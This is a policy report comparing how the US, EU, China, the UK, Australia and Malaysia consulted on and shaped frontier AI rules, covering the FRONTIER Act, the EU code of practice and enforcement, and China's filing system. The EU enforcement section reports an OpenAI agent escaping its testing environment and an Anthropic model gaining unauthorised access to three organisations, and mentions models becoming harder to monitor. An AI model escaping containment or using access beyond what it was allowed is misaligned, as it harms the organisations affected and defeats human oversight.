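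The procedure has two stages. The Secretary of Commerce can first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement, that lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary normally gives the company a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but can act without warning if the danger is too immediate for that. The company may request a hearing within ten days. The Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order and has 30 days to decide. A final order requires a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

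Except for constitutional challenges, courts could not review a provisional order until the final order was issued, so a company might lose a product for weeks because of one official's decision. This gives the official a lot of power, but a slow procedure would be useless against a model that was already doing serious damage. Companies that disobey could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who disobeys wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

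An order can cover a model that the company uses only internally, modified versions of that model, and later models trained on its outputs. The order binds the developer and anyone who knowingly acts with the developer. It apparently does not bind a stranger running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so the problem of recalling such models remains.

### Did the feedback cause the changes?

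The sponsors are sure that feedback on the draft changed the bill. In *What They're Saying*, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan credits "seven weeks of stakeholder feedback" with narrowing the preemption and sharpening the rules on audits and reporting. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, thanked researchers, experts and civil society groups for their input in a release from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, also thought the bill had incorporated much of the feedback, as did Encode AI and Secure AI Now, which campaign for AI safety rules.

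All of these people have reasons to say so, since sponsors want to look responsive and advocates want their donors and allies to know they are effective. Trahan's office also selected the quotations, none of which comes from an AI developer, a trade union or a state official. A discussion draft has no docket, so outsiders can compare the text only with the published criticism, not with the submissions. The result of that comparison differs from one change to another.

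Feedback best explains why the bill preempts less state law than the draft did. Critics had publicly attacked the draft's broad preemption clause, and Bullock had suggested matching the preemption to the federal duties. In July, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office described the new clause in almost the same terms as Bullock's suggestion, and named the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as its targets. The clause appears to leave California's law on training data in place. Bullock, who had opposed passing the draft as written, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

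The July bill's emergency power probably owes more to events than to commentators. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock criticised the government for improvising with legal powers that nobody had designed for AI, and for giving the company no due process. The bill gives the affected company a hearing and makes the new procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That last clause seems to respond to the Fable 5 order. Commentators may also have influenced the drafting, but much of what they were commenting on was the order itself.

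A serious security incident became public shortly before the bill was introduced. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported an attack, and five days later OpenAI gave its own account of what its AI had done. Several people quoted by Trahan's office alluded to recent events, and Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now named this incident. It surely helped the bill's reception, but it is less likely to have prompted the emergency power. That power takes up about sixteen pages of detailed procedure, which drafters rarely produce in a few days, and it already appears in a summary whose file name is dated 21 July.

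The 72-hour deadline is harder to explain, because a single number can be changed quickly. The incident may have prompted it, but so may the existing state laws. The draft's 15-day deadline matched California's, and the 72-hour deadline matches New York's. The yearly audit seems to come from Illinois, whose law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". The same words appear in the July bill. People who sent in comments may have recommended following these state laws, or the staff may have consulted the laws on their own.

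The sponsors moved away from what critics wanted on whistleblower protection. The June draft protected employees only if they reported a violation of federal law on AI. Bullock wanted it to cover serious dangers from legal work as well, and reported that Trahan's office seemed willing to consider this. The July bill dropped the whole section. The sponsors may have done this because a narrower bill has fewer committees to get through. The new bill kept the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department, and whistleblowers would have taken their complaints to the Department of Labor.

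The claim about feedback is about half right. Critics got most of what they wanted on preemption, their loudest complaint. Changes on other issues may instead have come from state laws the sponsors could copy, or from a series of alarming news stories. Some changes, such as lighter audits for mid-sized developers, also favoured industry, but the published praise does not show who asked for them.

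### Unfinished business

AVERI supported the July bill, the FRONTIER Act, but asked Congress not to override state laws before their federal replacements were ready. The bill would not delay this preemption, although it would give large developers a year to publish their safety frameworks and undergo their first audits. It would also bar states from imposing new catastrophic-risk rules on any AI developer, including those too small to have obligations under the federal law.

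The bill would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge instead of CAISI. A critical post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that only a single line in the definitions provides for this position. Yet the official would have to write rules on safety frameworks, verifiers and model changes within 180 days. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which Trahan's office compared with a current budget of $15 million. The July bill has no equivalent sum, only a registration fee to cover the cost of running the developer register, so the new regulator could easily miss its deadlines for lack of money.

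LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as in House committees in September. By December Trahan had revised it again. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the news site Transformer reported that the new version would not override stronger state laws, which removes much of Obernolte's original reason for negotiating. Transformer also noted that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, unlike two rival proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Those two would also go further in controlling how companies release or develop models. None of the three had become law.

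As tends to happen with discussion drafts, the drafting was fast and critics could argue about actual clauses, which is much more useful than answering a general question about priorities. But anyone without contacts in Washington had to trust that a congressional office would read their email, and six months after the draft appeared no company had a new legal duty. If Congress passed the bill, it would have more legal force than any other route covered here. It would also lead to more consultation, because every regulation under the July text would have to go through notice-and-comment rulemaking.

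### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use the term that way, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

Dates for carrying out the Accord followed on 3 December. According to Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Minimum standards for internal controls, the checks a company runs on its own staff and systems, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

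The Accord's signatories had about three months after signing to hire auditors, which is very fast for AI policy. NTIA took almost a year just to recommend audits, and under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the first audits would not be due until a year after Congress passed the law.

The process is fast partly because it leaves people out. The known parties to the Accord are the White House and the companies. Private talks leave no docket, so a researcher or state official who disagrees with a term cannot find out who proposed it or what the alternatives were. It makes sense to consult the companies because they have much of the relevant knowledge, but they also have the most to gain from easy terms, and the people who would normally point this out were not visibly involved.

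A voluntary commitment has little legal force. The President cannot fine a company for breaking one. The FTC could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but it would have to prove that the company had misled consumers, which is hard if the promise was vague. The next administration could also drop the arrangement, as the Trump administration dropped most of Biden's.

The companies may still feel that they have to comply. In June, the Commerce Department showed that it could force a model off the market within days, using powers that did not come from any AI law. That gives companies a good reason to keep their promises to the White House, but only as long as the White House cares about those promises. It has less effect on companies that promised nothing. Amazon and Microsoft, which also train large models, are not among the six, and neither is any Chinese developer.

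## How did the European Union draw up its rules for general-purpose models?

The European Union passed a binding law first and consulted on most of the details afterwards. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and gives developers of general-purpose models a short list of duties. Over the next two years the European Commission asked outsiders for help with a code of practice on how to meet those duties, guidelines on which models and companies the duties apply to, and a regulation on how the Commission investigates. Many of NTIA's commenters had argued about whether to regulate these models at all. It was too late for that in the EU, but respondents could still argue about how much the law required.

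### What the Act settled and what it left open

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its proposal mostly sorted AI systems by intended use. The European Parliament and the member states added rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The talks nearly failed over these rules in late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the models themselves. The compromise put binding duties in the law and left most of the detail to a code. Leaving the detail to a code was also practical, because methods of testing models change within months and the EU takes years to amend a law.

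The Act uses the word "provider" for a company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider must keep technical documentation and give it to regulators who ask. It must also give firms that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders who have opted out of AI training, and publish a summary of its training content. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

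Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act identifies mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, have further duties. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model and the equipment it runs on against attack, and evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission gave examples of the risks, including chemical and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights.

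The Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, but it does not specify which tests to use, who should run them or what level of risk is too high for release. Article 56 required the AI Office to have a code of practice ready by 2 May 2025 to fill these gaps.

Following the code is voluntary. In its call for participants, the European Commission (2024) said that once a harmonised standard existed, meaning a European technical standard that regulators have accepted, providers could rely on that instead. They could also show compliance by "alternative adequate means". If the code turned out to be inadequate, the Commission would write common rules itself. Companies had good reason to take part, because boycotting the code would not have removed their duties and might have left officials to work out the details alone.

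### Writing the Code of Practice

On 30 July 2024, the AI Office opened a public consultation on general-purpose models and a separate call for people to help draft a code of practice. The consultation drew more than 430 responses, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Applicants to help with the drafting had until 25 August, and the AI Office checked that they were eligible. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting, held online on 30 September. They included model developers, firms that build on the models, campaign groups, copyright holders and academics.

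The AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who read the participants' submissions and wrote the drafts. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names the chairs, among them Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, who led the group on technical ways to reduce risk. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the other three groups, which covered transparency and copyright, the identification and assessment of systemic risks, and companies' internal governance.

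In each round the chairs published a draft, the groups discussed it online, and participants could send written comments. The chairs also held separate workshops for model providers. The first was on 23 October, before there was a draft. In *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the European Commission said the draft it released on 14 November was based on that workshop and the public consultation. The working groups discussed the draft the following week.

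The second draft came out on 19 December, and the European Commission wanted written comments by 15 January, so much of the comment period fell over Christmas and New Year. Two of the five working group sessions on that draft took place after the deadline. Provider workshops followed a week later.

The chairs released the third draft on 11 March 2025, about three weeks later than planned. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) listed two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of systemic-risk models. Comments closed on 30 March, and there was no fourth public draft for participants to comment on. The final code, in which the chairs had condensed the 16 commitments into ten, appeared on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

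The final code has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter explains what a company's policy should contain. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with systemic-risk models.

Unlike most consultations, this process let outsiders see whether an objection had changed the next version and object again if it hadn't. It was also exhausting. A campaign group with one person working on AI had to read long technical drafts within weeks, while a large developer could assign a team.

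### Must outsiders test the model?

The chairs and the companies disagreed for months about external evaluation. The Act requires providers to evaluate their models but does not require anyone else to do so. One of its recitals (the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law) mentions internal testing and independent external testing as alternatives. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted developers to involve independent experts, but the negotiators left that out of the final duties.

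In the first draft, the chairs asked companies to enable independent expert assessment throughout a model's life, as appropriate. That qualifier would have allowed a company to argue that its model needed very little assessment.

The third draft was much firmer. A company would have to obtain an independent external assessment of systemic risk before putting a model on the market, unless the model was similar to ones already known to be safe enough. After release, the company would also have to help outside researchers examine the model. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, complained that the draft still required burdensome external risk assessments.

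The final code kept the requirement but narrowed it. The third draft covered assessments of systemic risk in general, which could include the company's reasoning and precautions. The final version covers only evaluations of the model, which qualified outsiders must carry out in addition to the company's own tests unless one of two exceptions applies.

The first exception is for a model that is at least as safe, on the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the process. The second is for a company that looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. That company must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, companies must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, again with an exception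 for similarly safe models.

Whether this works depends largely on the exceptions. The company first judges whether a new model is similar to an old one, and it has an interest in saying yes. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so a company could search in good faith and still not find one. The final text is still much stronger than the first draft, even though the companies that opposed it had better access to the chairs than anyone else.

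### Complaints about access and overreach

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that investigate lobbying, published a critical account of the drafting. They argued that model providers had privileged access because they could discuss the drafts directly with the chairs. They said other participants could often do little more in meetings than vote for questions on an online platform.

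The Commission answered that providers were the "main addressees" of the code and attended the workshops in addition to the working groups. It promised to share minutes with all participants, but it said the workshops ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what was said but not who said it. Readers of the minutes therefore could not tell which company had asked for what. In March 2025, when the chairs were already on the last draft, they also announced plans for extra workshops with civil society and downstream firms.

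The official timetable shows that the critics were right about unequal access. The Commission's reason is a fairly good one for consulting developers on technical facts, because they know which tests are feasible and how long they take. It is a weaker reason for giving companies extra time with the chairs to discuss how strict the rules should be. Legislators are also partly to blame, because Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite providers to help draw up a code but gives civil society only a supporting role.

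It is harder to show that access determined the result, since outside evaluation stayed in the code despite the companies' objections. The critics had a stronger case on fundamental rights, which the third draft moved to a list of risks that companies only had to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission. The final code still names only four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For other risks, including those to fundamental rights, a company first works out whether its model poses them on a systemic scale.

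Companies had the opposite complaint. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", in a post quoted in *Tech companies decide whether to sign EU's AI code of practice*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", in remarks reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

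That does not really answer Kaplan, since a company can help design a rule and still think it has no legal basis. A better answer is that no company has to sign the code, and a provider that objects to outside evaluators can try to satisfy the Act in another way. Kaplan still had a point about evaluation, because the code asks for something the Act treats as optional, and the Commission decides whether a company's alternative is good enough.

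### Who signed

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed in August 2025 that the code was adequate. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Meta refused to sign. A later list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 full signatories, including Anthropic.

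xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. The big Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Signing the code has advantages. With signatories, the European Commission concentrates on checking whether they keep their commitments. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That is an overstatement, since Meta refused, but the Commission did make refusing less attractive.

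### Who counts as a provider after changing a model?

While the chairs were finishing the code, the Commission consulted on its non-binding guidelines. From 22 April to 22 May 2025 it asked what a general-purpose model is, who its provider is and when a company has placed it on the market. It published the final guidelines on 18 July, about two weeks before the duties began to apply.

Deciding who provides a model is difficult because many firms adapt models that others trained. A bank, for example, might train an existing model further on its own documents. If every such change made a firm a provider, thousands of firms would have to document models they barely understood. But if no change did, a company could substantially rebuild a model and leave the duties with the original developer.

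In April the Commission proposed that a firm modifying a model would become a provider if the modification used more than about 3 × 10²¹ operations, a third of the threshold it was then proposing for a general-purpose model. The final guidelines replaced this fixed amount with a relative one, so a firm normally becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

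Suppose the bank starts from a model that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and uses 10²² to adapt it. Under the April proposal, the bank would have been a provider. Under the final guidelines it is not, because it would have to use more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundred times as many. A firm that exceeds its cutoff has duties only for the modification. If a firm cannot find out or estimate how many operations the original model took to train, its cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold.

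The relative test is an improvement for most purposes, since the same amount of extra training can transform a small model but hardly affect a large one. It also clearly benefited firms that adapt models. But the amount of computation used is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Someone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model with very little training, and would usually stay far below the threshold.

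### How the Commission may investigate

The third consultation concerned enforcement. The Act lets the Commission evaluate models and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it left the procedure to be set later. The Commission published a draft regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) advised developers to consider responding because the proposed powers were broad.

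The business association AI & Partners objected on the first day. According to PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing news site, the association thought that demanding the same access a company gives its employees was inconsistent, because companies differ. It wanted access to be "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives", and complained that a company could not contest the terms before complying.

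The Commission adopted the final text on 20 July as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It differs only in fairly small ways from the draft as PPC Land described it.

| | Draft, March 2026 | Regulation, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days |
| Access to the model | Up to everything employees can access | Employee-level access or more, if appropriate to the evaluation |
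| Logs of what the Commission does | Company may have to disable and remove them | Company may have to disable them |
| Independence of outside experts | Check of contracts with the provider over the previous 12 months | Check of contracts with any provider over at least 12 months |

The final text gives companies an extra week to defend themselves. It also requires the Commission's demands for access to suit the purpose of the evaluation, which is close to what AI & Partners wanted. But the Commission can still demand employee-level access, and that is no longer the maximum. The regulation has no special procedure for contesting the terms in advance, though a company can ask for more time, raise concerns about an expert's independence, or go to the EU courts. The preamble does not discuss the comments, so it is unclear which of these changes they caused.

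Access can include the model's parameters, its source code and the computers that host it. Without such access, a company could show the Commission a version that behaves better than the one it sells or uses internally. The power to switch off logging is meant to stop a developer from seeing the evaluators' questions and training the model to answer them well.

The regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure, before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence appears to show a breach of the Act. The regulation does not limit how long the order can last or guarantee the company a hearing first. The FRONTIER Act in the United States would do better on both points, but the European power requires an apparent breach of the law, not just a danger.

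Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can then see the documents mentioned in them, with trade secrets removed, and reply in up to 50 pages. A few outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file under strict confidentiality terms. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

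### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The procedural regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from downstream firms.

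The AI Office took the first formal step on 24 August, when it sent providers a request titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, found it less simple than its title implied, and noted in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions.

According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked companies how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, and how much access they give outside evaluators. The last question concerns the most disputed part of the code. The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data.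 If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and after that the company risks a fine.

In September a journalist asked the Commission about recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Despite this warning, the Commission had so far only asked questions.

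Those incidents became the first test of the Act's limits. In the Hugging Face attack that summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment. In another case, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

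Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. If the exemption applies, a company could cause serious damage with an unreleased model and owe the AI Office no explanation under the Act. Signatories to the code, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to manage risks during development as well, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. To cover such incidents, the Commission would probably need the legislators to change the Act.

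According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked the two companies for more information in November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Future Society and two other non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders that month to go beyond requests for information and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also pointed out that the strictest duties rest largely on what companies say about themselves, and asked the EU, which had little capacity to check those statements, to build more. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and the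 unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

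## How have other governments consulted?

China, the United Kingdom, Australia and Malaysia all consulted at an earlier stage than the European Union, but some had decided much more than others beforehand. China published a nearly finished regulation. The UK asked about a plan that included no new law. Australia proposed binding rules and then dropped them. Malaysia consulted on the outline of a bill.

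### China: a strict draft and a softer final text

On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, released draft measures on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) and took comments until 10 May. Baidu had launched the first big Chinese chatbot less than four weeks earlier. DigiChina's translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), has 21 articles and lacks only the date they would take effect.

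The CAC and six other agencies issued the final text on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August. Comparing the draft with the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) shows that most of the changes helped companies.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the organisation does not serve the public |
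| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All services offered to the public | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Prohibited output | Retraining within three months to prevent a repeat | Prompt removal, correction of the model and a report to the authorities |
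| Users' identities | Provider must require real identity information | No such clause |
| Profiling of users | Forbidden | No such clause |
| Overreliance and addiction | Precautions for all users | Precautions for minors |
| Fines set by the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The change on training data probably mattered most. No developer can guarantee the truth of billions of web pages, so the draft would have put every chatbot in breach from launch. The final text requires developers to try to make training data accurate, rather than guarantee that it is. It applies the same standard to chatbots' answers, which the draft had required to be true.

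Some of the other concessions are smaller than they look. Library of Congress' *China* (2023) notes that the final measures dropped the sentence making providers responsible for the legality of their training data. But Article 7 still requires them to use data from lawful sources and not to infringe intellectual property. The largest fine in the draft was about $14,000, a trivial amount for Baidu, and regulators kept the power to suspend a service. The identity rule was based on the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force. The requirement that output reflect "core socialist values" also remained.

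Companies probably had some influence. Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* attributes several changes to feedback from legal experts and from firms such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, some of which had commented publicly on the draft. But the six agencies that joined the CAC in issuing the final text included those responsible for industry, science and economic planning, and they may have wanted softer rules regardless of the public comments. China has no public docket for the measures, so outsiders cannot tell how much each affected the text. The CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed, which was enough time to act on a few well-known complaints but not to consider many new ones carefully.

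### What a Chinese chatbot must go through before launch

The security assessment and filing come from a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which gave companies ten working days after launch to file. For generative AI, the CAC created a much stricter process but left most of it out of the measures. The best account is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, for which the pseudonymous researcher Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 after they had guided AI companies through the process.

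A company usually begins with the ordinary algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. If its product is open to the public, it must then prepare a second, much larger filing that includes a report on its own security assessment, the rules its human data labellers followed, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A technical document, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, explains how to do the assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted more than 30 specific risks in it. Some would be familiar anywhere, such as bias and leaks of personal data, while others concern how a model should answer questions about Chinese history and politics.

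The company also opens test accounts so that officials can try the model before launch. Some of the lawyers believed the CAC had outsourced this testing to other organisations. If the testers are unhappy with the answers, the company trains the model further and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds.

Scholars disagree about whether this is a licence. Angela Zhang, a law professor, reported that lawyers thought many firms only had to register. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, found that regulators withheld their acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan. An agency that can keep a product offline until it is satisfied has the main power of a licensing authority, whatever the measures call it. It is impossible to say how hard the process is, because the CAC publishes only successful filings and a company that falls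 short can keep trying.

The July 2023 narrowing of the rule also had less effect than the text suggests. The CAC has generally treated chatbots and image generators that are open to the public as able to influence public opinion, so nearly all of them have to file.

China therefore has compulsory testing by or for the government before release, which many of NTIA's commenters were still arguing about in 2023. There is no official account of what the testers check, but the lawyers all expected them to focus on whether the model says anything politically unacceptable. A model could pass such a test and still help somebody break into a computer network.

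The system has grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 190 models by August 2024, and the total reached 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had gone through a simpler registration with local offices because they run on a model that has already been filed. This is a sensible way to handle a model with many uses, since officials examine it once instead of repeating the full process for every product built on it. The measures are still "interim" after more than three years. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported in November that China had no national law specifically on AI, though the government planned to speed up work on one.

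### United Kingdom: principles now, a law later

The UK government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023 and took comments for twelve weeks. The white paper proposed that existing regulators, such as those for data protection and medicines, apply five principles to AI in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to contest decisions. It proposed no new regulator and, at first, no new legal duties, though the government expected to give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles later on. It encouraged companies to use audits, impact assessments and technical standards but did not require any of them.

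The white paper recognised that general-purpose models do not fall within any one regulator's remit, but said that it was too early for specific rules on them. It asked respondents whether measuring computing power could help the government oversee the models.

The government replied on 6 February 2024, after receiving more than 400 written responses. It left the principles voluntary and put off the legal duty on regulators. It gave regulators £10 million to build expertise and asked the main ones to publish their plans by the end of April.

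The UK government's position on the most capable general-purpose models had moved further. It now made a case for future binding requirements on the few companies that develop them, and wrote that every country would eventually need legislation, once the risks were better understood. Respondents may have contributed to this change, but so may other events in the meantime. In November 2023 the UK hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models, and it set up an AI Safety Institute to do the testing. The response gave no date for a law and no criteria for deciding when the risks were understood well enough, so a later government could always say that it was too soon.

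Labour won the election in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that month repeated the aim. No bill followed. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, continued to test models, but with the developers' agreement and without a legal right of access.

In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. At the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, responded by urging countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)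 that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British bill.

There is a reasonable argument for this order, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and a British law would have limited power over what they do at home. But an international statement of principles carries no fines, so Britain would still need a law to enforce it. The government could draft that law during the talks. It could also consult on a draft, which it has not done for frontier models in the two years since the King's Speech.

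### Australia: two consultations and two changes of mind

Australia's industry department published a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, on 1 June 2023. It asked where existing law fell short and whether companies should match precautions such as impact assessments, human oversight and monitoring to the level of risk. The department extended the deadline by about a week, to 4 August, and received roughly 500 submissions. In an interim response in January 2024, the government concluded that voluntary commitments were not enough for high-risk uses and said it would consider compulsory ones.

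The Australian government published its proposals on 5 September 2024 in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, and gave people until 4 October to respond. Under the ten proposed guardrails, organisations would have to manage risks, test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, keep records that outsiders could check, and give people affected by AI a way to challenge its decisions. They would also have to show compliance through a conformity assessment, which the developer, an outside firm or a public body could carry out. Depending on the final rules, an organisation could therefore have met this requirement without an independent audit.

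The paper proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models, whatever their intended use. This would have covered far more models than the EU's systemic-risk category and imposed heavier duties than the EU places on ordinary general-purpose models. The government had not decided what kind of law to use. It asked whether to amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law to guide those amendments, or write a single AI act for the whole economy.

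None of this became law. After the May 2025 election a new minister, Tim Ayres, took over the work. That August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had shown where existing law was inadequate. In December 2025 the government published a national AI plan, in which it promised to balance the gains from AI with protecting people from harm, according to SBS News' *Government announces long-awaited national plan for artificial intelligence*. The plan left out the guardrails and relied mainly on existing laws and a new AI safety institute.

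The government changed direction again seven months later. In a speech on 15 July 2026, reported by the University of Sydney (2026), the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, promised national standards for AI that would be "Clear, consistent and mandatory". In *Five decisions that will define Australia’s AI future*, the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth called this a decisive shift away from voluntary guidance. A new Office of AI in Albanese's department will design the standards, and the government expects to bring the legislation to parliament in early 2027.

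These standards differ in substance from the 2024 guardrails. The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* describes the result as a framework for "large data centres and AI training". The most concrete proposals would require data centres to pay for their grid connections and use as little water as possible (White & Case's *Australian AI Update*), and AI companies to compensate Australian creatives (Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*). The standards are also supposed to cover national security, which might involve some testing of models, but the government has said much less about that.

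On 20 August, both houses of Australia's Parliament appointed a joint committee to review whether existing laws on AI are adequate, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The industry department asked much the same question in June 2023.

### Malaysia: three weeks to comment on a bill

Malaysia's government decided to legislate before it opened its consultation. In June 2026, the Digital Minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described the planned AI Governance Bill as a preventive layer on top of existing laws, according to The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026). The National AI Office published its consultation paper on 10 July and closed the consultation on 31 July.

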